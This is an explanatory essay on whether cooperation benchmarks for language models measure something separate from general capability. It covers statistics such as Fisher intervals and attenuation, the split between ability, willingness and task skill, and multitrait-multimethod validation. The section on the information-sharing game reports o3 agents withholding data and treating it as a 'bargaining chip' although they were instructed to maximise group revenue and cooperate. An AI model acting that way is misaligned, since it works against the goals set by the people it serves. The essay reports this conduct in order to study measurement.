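In economic games, by contrast, a general capability score would probably predict cooperation and trust poorly, although neither of the following results tests this directly. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models in public goods games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), cooperation rates varied 48-fold across models, and the company behind a model explained more of the variance in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did.

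### Few models and wide intervals

A correlation from a handful of models is only a rough estimate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Because a correlation cannot go above 1 or below −1, the interval around a high value should stretch further towards zero than towards 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by converting the correlation *r* into another quantity, *z*:

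z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For *n* independent models, *z* has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. The 95% interval for *z* runs from z − 1.96/√(n − 3) to z + 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both ends back into correlations gives the interval for the correlation.

For the correlation of 0.71 in ALEM, *z* is 0.887. With 13 models, the margin is 1.96/√10, or 0.62, so *z* could lie between 0.267 and 1.507, which converts back to a correlation between 0.26 and 0.91. A correlation of 0.26 would be low by Ren and colleagues' standard, and 0.91 would be higher than the correlation between the SAT and ACT maths tests.

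| Number of models | Interval if the observed correlation is 0.40 | Interval if it is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.42 to 0.86 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 13 | −0.19 to 0.78 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| 41 | 0.11 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 156 | 0.26 to 0.52 | 0.61 to 0.77 |

Fisher's formula is for ordinary correlations and gives slightly too narrow intervals for rank correlations, but it is close enough to show how little the small studies can rule out. For the herding result under weak influence, the interval runs from about −0.85 to 0. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.16 between cooperation and chatbot ratings for eight models, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.78.

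### Related models

The formula also assumes that the models are independent, and they rarely are. Of ALEM's 13 models, six are Qwen, three are Gemma and two are Llama. If the models in each series were near-copies of one another, the sample would contain only five separate cases, and the interval around 0.71 would run from −0.46 to 0.98. The right interval is somewhere between that one and the one for 13 independent models, since a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model is not a copy of one with 122 billion.

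Clusters of models can also create a correlation by themselves. The herding study had five reasoning models and eight others, and the reasoning models generally herded less. If all five had ranked above the other eight on the intelligence index and below them on herding, with no relationship inside either group, the rank correlation would still be −0.71. That is close to the −0.733 and −0.719 that Hashemi and colleagues found for unpredictability. The actual groups overlapped a little, because GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, herded more than some of the non-reasoning models. But the results could largely reflect one difference in how developers trained the two groups, rather than a steady decline in herding as capability increases.

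In economic games, models cluster by company. If the company with the most cooperative models also has the most capable ones, cooperation and capability will correlate across the whole sample. If its rivals have the most capable models next year, the correlation may vanish or reverse, even though no company has changed its approach to cooperation.

### Range and floor effects

A wide range of capability in the sample raises the correlation, as does a wide range of release dates. Suppose that cooperation and capability correlate at 0.8 across all models, and that the relationship is linear with the same scatter at every level of capability. Among models with half the original spread in capability, the correlation would be about 0.55, and with a quarter of the spread, about 0.32. Each figure is correct for its sample. The wide sample shows whether the benchmark can tell a weak model from a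 strong one, and a narrow sample shows whether it can distinguish between the models a buyer might actually choose from.

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that most scores are near the bottom. In ALEM, language models' average reward stayed at about 6% on the easy, medium and hard settings, while agents that Tessera and colleagues trained specifically for the game fell from 21.4% on easy to 15.3% on hard. Tessera and colleagues think the averages stayed flat because most language models coordinate too unreliably for the extra difficulty to matter. Scores bunched near zero usually weaken a correlation, as do scores bunched near the maximum.

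A floor effect can also raise the correlation. Models that cannot follow the rules or the answer format will come last on the cooperation benchmark and on most other benchmarks, and in a small sample a few such models can produce a strong correlation by themselves. The correlation would then reflect basic competence at following instructions, even if the stronger models differed mainly in cooperation.

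### Unreliable scores

Random error in the scores usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Spearman, who proposed *g*, also worked out by how much. If *reliability* is the correlation between two independent runs of the same test, then on average:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a cooperation benchmark has a reliability of 0.5, the capability score has a reliability of 0.95, and the true correlation between them is 0.9. The observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √0.475, or 0.62. A noisier benchmark would have a lower observed correlation, so it would appear more distinct from capability. Adding enough random noise to the benchmark's scores would bring the correlation below Ren and colleagues' threshold of 0.40.

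The *correction for attenuation* estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.35, with reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.95, becomes 0.35 / 0.534, or 0.66. A cooperation score that seemed mostly independent of capability would then share over 40% of its variance with capability.

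In economic games, it can be hard to say which number should count as a model's cooperation score. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse*, Llama 4 Scout cooperated almost every time when it saw zero or three past rounds, and almost never when it saw one, two or five. With 80 past rounds, it cooperated 66.6% of the time on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.9 percentage points. Two runs close to 100% and one close to 0% would give roughly those figures.

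Repeating a test under identical conditions can also overstate its reliability. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) covers 12,000 pairings of agents in games where the researchers scaled all the payoffs together. In game theory, this doesn't change the best choice, but the models' cooperation rates changed by amounts that depended on the model and the language of the prompt. A benchmark that uses a single payoff scale might therefore give the same result every time and still rank the models differently from an equivalent benchmark with larger payoffs. To estimate reliability fairly, researchers would need to vary such details between runs.

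The correction cannot make up for a small sample. The interval has to be divided by the same square root, so for 13 models the corrected 0.66 has an interval from −0.47 to beyond 1. If a researcher underestimates the reliability, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. The correction also removes only random error. If both tests favour models that write long answers, for example, that shared advantage remains in the corrected figure.

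### Reading a high or low correlation

A benchmark can measure cooperation and still correlate highly with general capability, since cooperative ability probably draws on general skills. It may also contain information that the capability score lacks. If the two scores correlate at 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variance in cooperation scores. If the cooperation scores have a reliability of 0.95, random error accounts for another 5%. The remaining 14% could reflect cooperative skill or something incidental to the test.

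A low correlation is no easier to interpret. Ren and colleagues stress that it does not indicate whether a benchmark is good. Random scores would pass their test because they are unrelated to capability. Reliable scores can also be misleading. If a company trains its models to be agreeable, they may cooperate in almost any game, even with a partner who always defects. Their scores would be consistent and largely independent of capability, but a developer who needed an agent to negotiate for a customer would be wrong to treat those scores as evidence of skill at working with others.

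## Ability, willingness and task skill in a cooperation score

Suppose four friends take an hour to put up a tent. They may have coordinated badly, with two of them holding the same pole while nobody held the other. One of them may have been unwilling to help. Or they may have worked well together but never put up a tent before. You can't tell from the time alone which of these happened.

A cooperation score can combine cooperative ability, willingness to cooperate and task skill. Task skill is whatever the job requires apart from dealing with others, such as finding the way around the map in Clean Up or fighting monsters in ALEM. Each probably relates differently to general capability, so a correlation between a cooperation score and capability is hard to interpret without knowing how much each contributes to the score.

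### What ability, disposition and task skill predict

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the difference between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) into a formula. For a capability, more is never worse. If a model has level θ and a task has difficulty *b*, the chance of success is

σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how steep the rise is. At θ = *b*, the chance is 50%.

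Each task has a lower and an upper limit for a propensity, and a model does well only if its propensity falls between them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a curve that rises at the lower limit by one that falls at the upper limit, then rescale the result so that the chance of success is 100% halfway between them. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the certain option and $5 for the long shot. A model chooses badly if it is reckless and takes the long shot, or if it is timid and takes the $10.

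Greater willingness to cooperate often raises a player's score only up to a point. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates gets nothing from a partner who always defects, and a player who never cooperates misses the gains available with a willing partner. In a set of games with both kinds of partner, moderately willing players may score best. The correlation between willingness and score could then be close to zero, even though willingness has a large effect on the score.

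Cooperative ability draws on general skills, so it should correlate positively with general capability. Task skill should too, and ordinary benchmarks may already test it directly. Willingness to cooperate depends largely on how a company trains its models. There is no obvious reason for it to rise or fall with capability, and the correlation could be positive or negative.

Suppose a cooperation score is the sum of ability, willingness and task skill, and each has the same standard deviation across models. Ability and task skill each correlate with general capability at 0.8 and have nothing else in common, while willingness is unrelated to either. The score will then correlate with capability at 1.6/√4.28, or 0.77. If the standard deviation of willingness is three times as large, the correlation falls to 0.46. But a benchmark with no willingness component would also give 0.46 if its reliability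 were only 0.27. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether willingness matters a great deal or the benchmark measures ability badly.

Adding the parts also assumes that strength in one makes up for weakness in another, which isn't true in many group tasks. For example, if an agent never manages to hand in its work, its generosity with information won't show up in its own results. Multiplying the parts would be more realistic for such tasks. Weak models would then score near zero however willing they were to cooperate, and differences in willingness would show only among models good enough at the task.

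### Free sharing among ten copies of a model

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut tried to keep the task so simple that a low score would point to a failure to cooperate. Ten agents running on the same model work at an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a region's market data. An agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what.

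On its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send pieces and hand in finished tasks as often as it likes. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that hands it in, so an agent gains nothing directly by withholding a piece. Every agent has instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

The best strategy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. Asking and receiving take one round and handing in takes the next, so each agent can finish its two tasks about ten times, which makes about 200 tasks for the group. A simple program that followed this strategy averaged 204, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling.

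Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.9% of the ceiling and GPT-4.1-mini only 5.8%. OpenAI's o3 reached 16.9%, while o3-mini, a smaller and generally weaker model, reached 50.4%. Yadav and colleagues compared these results with ratings of general capability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation between the results and the ratings was 0.16 (0.08 for ranks), and they concluded that capability does not predict cooperation.

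Eight models are too few to support that conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.16 runs from −0.61 to 0.78. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of eight independent models would reach statistical significance only about one time in three. Four of the models come from OpenAI and two from Google, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of capability, because voters may also reward a pleasant style.

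The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the correlation, but it is one pair chosen after seeing the results. It shows that a more capable model can do much worse, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Automating the requests or the replies

Yadav and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on comparing models. In one version, software asked the listed holders each round for every piece an agent was missing, and the agents had to decide whether to reply. In the other, the agents made their own requests and software answered each one truthfully. Yadav and colleagues treat the first version as a test of cooperation and the second as a test of competence. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the ceiling.

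| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini had fairly close scores when nothing was automated, 30.5% and 38.6%, but for opposite reasons. Flash did well when software made the requests and badly when its agents had to make them, so its agents shared readily but asked poorly. GPT-5-mini reached 95.3% when software supplied the replies but only 18.6% when its agents had to supply them. A developer who saw only the scores without automation would probably try the same fix for both models.

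For o3, automating the requests barely changed output (16.9% to 15.2%), while automating the replies raised it to 94.9%. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation because o3's general capability was the same in every version, so it can't explain the change. The o3 groups completed an average of 31.0 ± 14.5 tasks with requests automated and 193.6 ± 4.0 with replies automated, a gap far larger than the variation between runs.

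The experiment shows that o3's low score did not come from an inability to make requests or hand in tasks. It doesn't support the broader claim that capability does not predict cooperation, because eight models are too few to show how capability and willingness are related in general. The automated scores for willingness and competence correlate at about −0.17, with an interval from −0.78 to 0.60, so their relationship is unknown even in this one game.

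### Whether the agents were unwilling

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3. The researchers searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding or bargaining, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, an o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers paid agents a bonus of $1,000 for each piece they sent, o3's output rose from 34.4 tasks to 100.0. The bonus didn't teach the agents how to send information, so they must have been able to send more than they did without it.

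But o3's agents may have been willing to help the group and mistakenly believed that bargaining was the best way to maximise everyone's revenue. o3's output rose by 82.6% when the instructions spelled out the best strategy without offering any bonus, which suggests that poor reasoning was part of the problem. The instructions could also have made the agents more willing, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

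The prompt may also have encouraged bargaining. Yadav and colleagues say the environment had no financial framing, but every agent saw a board listing all the agents' revenues in dollars. When they hid the board, public messages and the agents' past notes, output rose by 22.1% for o3 and 29.4% for o3-mini but fell by 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

For o3-mini, the evidence of withholding is weak. Its groups reached 50.4% of the ceiling when agents asked each other for information but 17.2% when software made the requests. Unwillingness alone can't easily explain the difference, since agents that refused to share could not have reached 50.4%. The agents still answered 76.5% of the automated requests truthfully. Only 0.1% of their private notes contained bargaining or withholding language, even though the runs with private notes averaged just 27.2 tasks. A keyword search of the notes can miss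 agents that withhold without mentioning it, but o3-mini may also have just handled the stream of automated requests badly.

Automating the requests also didn't isolate willingness completely, because some agents failed to submit finished tasks. With requests automated, o3's agents submitted only 42.6% of the tasks for which they held all four pieces. Since they submitted 31.0 tasks, about 73 must have been ready, or 36% of the ceiling, so they also lacked the information for most of the possible tasks. They submitted every finished task when replies were automated, so they knew how to submit. They may have distrusted the information, because the instructions warn that other agents can alter a figure and that using an altered figure halves a task's revenue.

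All ten agents ran on the same model, so the score describes how a model works with copies of itself. In another note, an o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything. If every agent does that, nobody sends anything. An o3 agent might score much higher with nine generous partners, and a group of nine o3 agents might lower a generous partner's score.

### Why distinctness is not enough

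Even if o3's low score reflects a disposition, a sceptic can object that a disposition is almost certain to differ from capability, because developers can train a model to share more without making it better at chemistry. A low correlation with capability would then show that the benchmark measures some habit of the model, but it would not show that the habit is cooperation.

There is good evidence that a model's tendency to cooperate can change while its general capability stays the same. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote strategies for a repeated social dilemma after a prompt told them to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other at a rate of 0.006, while its cooperative strategies did so at 1.000. The same model can therefore come near the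 bottom or at the top of a cooperation ranking, depending on a few words in the prompt. The aggressive prompt worked less well on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other at a rate of 0.413.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured a habit unrelated to cooperation. They asked models to choose between options such as a red pot of money and a blue one, and estimated how strongly each model favoured one colour. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 clearly favoured red without being told to. When the researchers prompted the models to favour either colour to different degrees, the instructed and measured preferences correlated at 0.92 or more in all 12 models. A benchmark of this colour preference would probably give consistent scores that had little to do with general capability, but it would not measure cooperation.

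A disposition to cooperate can be related to capability, though the sceptic is right that a score's distinctness from capability proves little. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, covers 25 models. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. At Google, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models are usually more capable, so cooperation probably correlates negatively with capability among the OpenAI models and positively among the Google ones. Combining the two groups could produce a correlation near zero, even though cooperation changed steadily with capability within each company.

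Affonso also reports that Anthropic's cheaper models, the two Haikus, cooperated 39–40% of the time, while its four larger models did so 69–72% of the time. Cooperation might increase with capability in that company's models, but the difference in opponents may account for part of the gap. The Haikus played against other models as well as fixed strategies, while the larger models faced only fixed strategies, some of which always cooperate. An opponent's moves can strongly affect how often a model cooperates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected.

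By contrast, coordination scores, which depend more on ability, ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85 across the 25 models, with a standard deviation of 6% of the mean. Affonso concludes that companies' models have become similar in strategic competence and differ mainly in disposition. But we can't learn much about a link with general capability from scores this close together, and the games may be too easy to separate today's models.

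The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that agents may seem cooperative because they aren't competent enough to pursue their own goals, which could falsely reassure developers. Affonso's games ran for a known number of rounds, usually ten. In the last round, defecting always scores higher because the other player can't retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of the time up to round nine, but never in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Opus may value cooperation for itself, or it may not have applied this reasoning to the game, which Affonso says the experiment can't rule out.

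To show that a score distinct from general capability reflects cooperation, researchers need evidence that it changes as cooperation should, for example in response to how partners behave. In Affonso's data, Opus 4.6's behaviour depended heavily on what its opponent had just done, which a colour preference would not explain. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 22.2% after one defected, which makes no obvious sense as a cooperative strategy. A simple ranking by overall cooperation rate would still place it above GPT-5 Nano.

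A general willingness to cooperate should also show up in other games. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to trust more in games where one player sends money and hopes the other will return some, but they did not ask for less when bargaining over how to divide a sum. Affonso concludes that cooperation and aggressiveness in negotiation are separate dispositions. If so, a benchmark that tests only one would be a poor guide to the other.

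Another possible test is whether measuring a model's dispositions improves predictions of its performance. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly from the capabilities each question required. They then added how much each question depended on introversion, risk aversion and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this improved predictions by 0.019 on benchmarks not used in training. On benchmarks used in training, the improvement was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. None of these dispositions was cooperation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect dispositions to matter more in social settings but have not tested this.

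### Inferring abilities from what each scenario demands

Yadav and colleagues could automate parts of their game because they had designed it. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, had to use results from the Melting Pot contest, which had already finished. Twenty-three teams had entered agents, with up to three entries each in the final phase. The organisers ran these entries on 51 scenarios that they had held back until then. Most entries played each scenario 80 times, and eight weaker ones played each 20 times.

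The organisers had also marked whether each of 16 cooperative demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions, was present in each scenario. Tešić and colleagues used these labels to build a *measurement layout*, a statistical model that estimates an agent's abilities from its scores on tasks with different demands. For example, an entry that does well in most scenarios but badly in those that require reciprocity probably lacks the ability to reciprocate.

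Only seven demands were kept. Three were dropped because each appeared in exactly the same scenarios as another demand. Six more were dropped because agents scored higher in scenarios with these demands, whereas a demand that makes a task harder should lower the score.

For each entry, the model estimates seven abilities and a *base chance*, all between 0 and 1. It first treats every level of each ability as equally likely, then adjusts the estimates to fit the scores. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's matching ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. Because the numbers are multiplied, a strong ability can't fully make up for a missing one.

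One of Team 1's entries had a base chance of 0.824 and an estimated reciprocity of 0.421. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model would predict a score of 0.824⁷, or about 0.26. If the scenario required reciprocity, one of the seven factors would change to 0.421 and the predicted score would fall to about 0.13. For a Team 4 entry with a base chance of 0.806 and a reciprocity of 0.834, the predictions are 0.22 without any demands and 0.23 with reciprocity required. The model therefore predicts that Team 1's entry would beat Team 4's when no cooperation is needed but lose clearly when reciprocity is required.

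The layout for each entry uses only that entry's own scores, of which there are up to 816, each averaged over five episodes. The method can therefore estimate one agent's profile without a large sample of other agents, which avoids the main weakness of correlations across models.

Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries tended to have a higher base chance, but not consistently higher cooperative abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The contest organisers had separately reported that the winning entry used hand-written rules for particular game worlds. Tešić and colleagues therefore suggest that top entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

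The link between base chance and total score is partly built into the model. Base chance is used for every demand that a scenario lacks, and most scenarios have few demands, so an entry that scores well in general will almost automatically have a high base chance. Small differences in base chance also have a large effect on the expected score. When there are no demands, a base chance of 0.85 gives an expected score of 0.32, while 0.76 gives 0.15. The estimates of cooperative ability are better evidence, because they could have risen with total score and often did not. Even so, the strongest entries weren't poor at every kind of cooperation. Team 1's entry, for example, had an estimate of 0.981 for doing well as a visitor among unfamiliar agents.

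These "abilities" don't separate ability from willingness either. An agent that could reciprocate but chose not to would get the same low score, and so the same low estimate, as one that couldn't. The base chance reflects both general competence and anything else that helps when none of the seven demands is present, including rules written for one particular map.

Tešić and colleagues trained the layouts on 80% of the data and tested how well they predicted scores in the other 20%. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that a model predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For most entries, the layouts did better than guessing the entry's mean score. Two standard machine-learning methods, XGBoost and TabPFN, did slightly better still when given the same demands, but they don't estimate an agent's abilities.

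Tešić and colleagues chart R² for each entry instead of giving a single overall figure. For several entries, none of the methods predicted well, so they analysed the ability profiles only where the layout's R² was above 0.25. Even above that threshold, up to three-quarters of the variation in an entry's scores could be unexplained.

The test was also easier than predicting performance in a new scenario. The researchers divided the data by blocks of episodes, not by scenario, so the layouts had already been fitted to other results from almost every scenario in the test. Good predictions could therefore show that an agent behaves consistently in familiar scenarios without showing that the estimated abilities would carry over to unfamiliar ones.

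Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that some demands appear in only a few scenarios, which makes the matching abilities hard to estimate and may explain why entries barely differed in teaching or forgiveness. Some of the demands they removed might also reflect real abilities, but they had too little data to study them. They tested the method only on Melting Pot and did not account for differences between its game worlds. If most scenarios that require reciprocity take place in a world where moving around is difficult, an agent that moves clumsily would appear bad at reciprocity.

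## Multitrait-multimethod designs

When a clumsy agent scores low on reciprocity in worlds that are hard to move around in, the score mixes the construct (reciprocity) with the method (that kind of world), and one test can't separate them. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods each and comparing the correlations among all the scores. They called the table of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix, using "trait" to mean a construct.

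### The four comparison rules

Suppose a school wants to measure its pupils' courage and honesty, and asks both teachers and classmates to rate every pupil on each. Every pupil then has four scores, and there are six correlations between the four sets of scores. Two are for the same construct measured by different methods, such as teachers' and classmates' ratings of courage. Two are for different constructs measured by the same method, such as teachers' ratings of courage and of honesty. The other two are for different constructs measured by different methods, such as teachers' ratings of courage and classmates' ratings of honesty.

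Campbell and Fiske gave four rules for reading these correlations:

1. Scores for the same construct from different methods should correlate well above zero. This is evidence of convergent validity.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between scores that share neither construct nor method.
3. They should also be higher than those between scores for different constructs that come from the same method.
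4. The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

Rules 2 to 4 concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske thought rule 2 was almost too obvious to state, yet they found that published tests often failed it and most failed rule 3. One cause is the "halo effect", where a rater who thinks well of someone in one respect also rates them higher in others. In a 1920 study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63.

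Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test is a test of social intelligence, which Robert Thorndike compared with a test of mental alertness in 1936. Both tests had parts that relied on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, which Campbell and Fiske treated as three methods. The three social parts (remembering names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. Social and alertness parts that used different methods correlated at 0.33 on average, so the social parts correlated no more strongly with one another than with parts of the alertness test.

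Campbell and Fiske then swapped the roles, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the constructs and social or abstract subject matter as the method. Comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity of their own, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47 across the two kinds of subject matter. The social test had apparently measured ordinary mental skills through social material. A cooperation benchmark could fail in the same way if it measures reasoning through questions that involve colleagues.

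### An example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers measure both cooperation and reasoning in two ways, with an economic game and with judged dialogue. The game score for cooperation is how often a model contributes to a public pool. For reasoning, it is the points the model wins in a competitive game where it can work out the best move. In the dialogues, another language model reads a conversation and rates how well the tested model worked with its partner and how sound its arguments were. The correlations below are invented.

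| Pair of scores | Constructs dominate | Methods dominate | General capability dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by game, cooperation by dialogue | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning by game, reasoning by dialogue | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Cooperation by game, reasoning by game | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Cooperation by dialogue, reasoning by dialogue | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cooperation by game, reasoning by dialogue | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
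| Cooperation by dialogue, reasoning by game | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Where constructs dominate, scores for the same construct correlate at 0.60 and 0.65, higher than any other pair, so the matrix passes. Rule 4 doesn't apply because it needs at least three constructs. Two constructs have only one correlation between them, so there is no pattern to compare.

Where methods dominate, the two cooperation scores correlate at 0.35, which would look respectable on its own. But cooperation and reasoning correlate at 0.70 when the same judge marks both. Campbell and Fiske infer method variance from gaps like the one between this 0.70 and the 0.20 for scores that share neither construct nor method. If the scores are equally reliable and the two methods have nothing in common, the gap of 0.50 means that about half of the variance in the dialogue scores comes from the dialogue method, perhaps because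 the judge gives fluent writing higher marks.

The two cooperation scores correlate more strongly in the matrix where general capability dominates (0.70) than in the matrix that passes. Anyone who saw only the 0.70 would report strong convergent validity, although cooperation correlates just as strongly with reasoning in that matrix.

The differences that matter are small compared with the noise in a sample of language models. Even in the matrix that passes, researchers would need about 90 independent models for the difference between correlations of 0.60 and 0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

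### Existing benchmarks sorted by concept

Benchmark builders usually test one concept in one format, so existing benchmarks do not fill such a matrix. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Meera Desai and colleagues, adapts the rules to this situation. They labeled each of 56 benchmarks based on what its builders said it measured. Seventeen fell under four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 under seven safety concepts, such as bias and privacy. They then ran 53 models from 31 families on the benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels describe what the benchmarks measure, benchmarks with the same label should rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

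They dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. In four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. In the other four, the ranking depended on whether models answered in the form that the marking program expected. In one of these, bAbI, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label, and only summarisation was distinct. Safety benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often disagreed with others that had the same label, and some correlations were negative. Benchmarks for several other safety concepts, including ethics and privacy, correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of the same concept.

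Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two statistical models to predict which questions a language model would answer correctly. One gave the language model a single ability level for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate level for each. They scored the predictions on answers held back from the fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate levels should predict better.

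| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate levels |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| One unsafe behaviour, one capability | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separate levels helped less for a pair of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark than for a pair of reasoning benchmarks, so the data give no reason to treat knowledge and reasoning as different constructs. Ethics benchmarks behaved almost like additional capability benchmarks.

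Models that did well on refusal benchmarks, which reward turning down harmful requests, tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise turning down harmless ones. Desai and colleagues treat this as a success for discriminant validity, since over-refusal benchmarks were meant to capture something that refusal benchmarks missed.

However, a single trait could produce the same result. A very cautious model would turn down nearly everything, scoring high on refusal and low on over-refusal. The statistical model with one shared level can't represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other, as Desai and colleagues note. To get round this, they describe reversing the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but not for over-refusal. The large gain of 0.062 may therefore partly reflect a single trait with opposite effects on the two benchmarks. A similar result for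 cooperation and selfishness would not show that they were separate constructs.

The findings were similar for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after. Desai and colleagues suggest that future work subtract the first principal component to account for the general capability factor. They excluded all multi-turn tasks, and therefore most cooperation benchmarks.

### Shared format and shared concept

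Desai and colleagues then checked for method variance. They found that gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark, such as BBQ, agreed more than scores for the same kind of bias from two different benchmarks. This is the pattern in the "methods dominate" column.

They also tested, for the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that a program compares with a correct answer, and free answers that a language model judges. Shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and shared concept 0.138. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient for shared format rose to 0.526 and the one for shared concept fell to −0.058.

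Concept and format overlap heavily in this subset, so the evidence that automated judges distort scores is weaker than it looks. Judges scored every refusal benchmark except one and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so the regression can barely separate the effect of judging from the effect of testing refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with the other multiple-choice tests, as one would expect if format mattered more than concept, but it is only one benchmark. Researchers could settle the question by scoring the same concepts in both formats, as Campbell and Fiske recommended.

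### The relabelling test

A simpler test is to check whether a benchmark measures something other than the trait it is named for. BBQ is a bias benchmark with questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues subtracted BBQ's average correlation with the other bias benchmarks from its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring minus signs in both correlations. A positive difference means that the alternative label, reasoning, fits better than the current label, bias. For BBQ's accuracy score, the difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They calculated the interval by resampling whole families of models, because related models tend to score alike. OR-Bench, an over-refusal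 benchmark, had differences between −0.62 and −0.52 against three capability concepts, which supports its current label.

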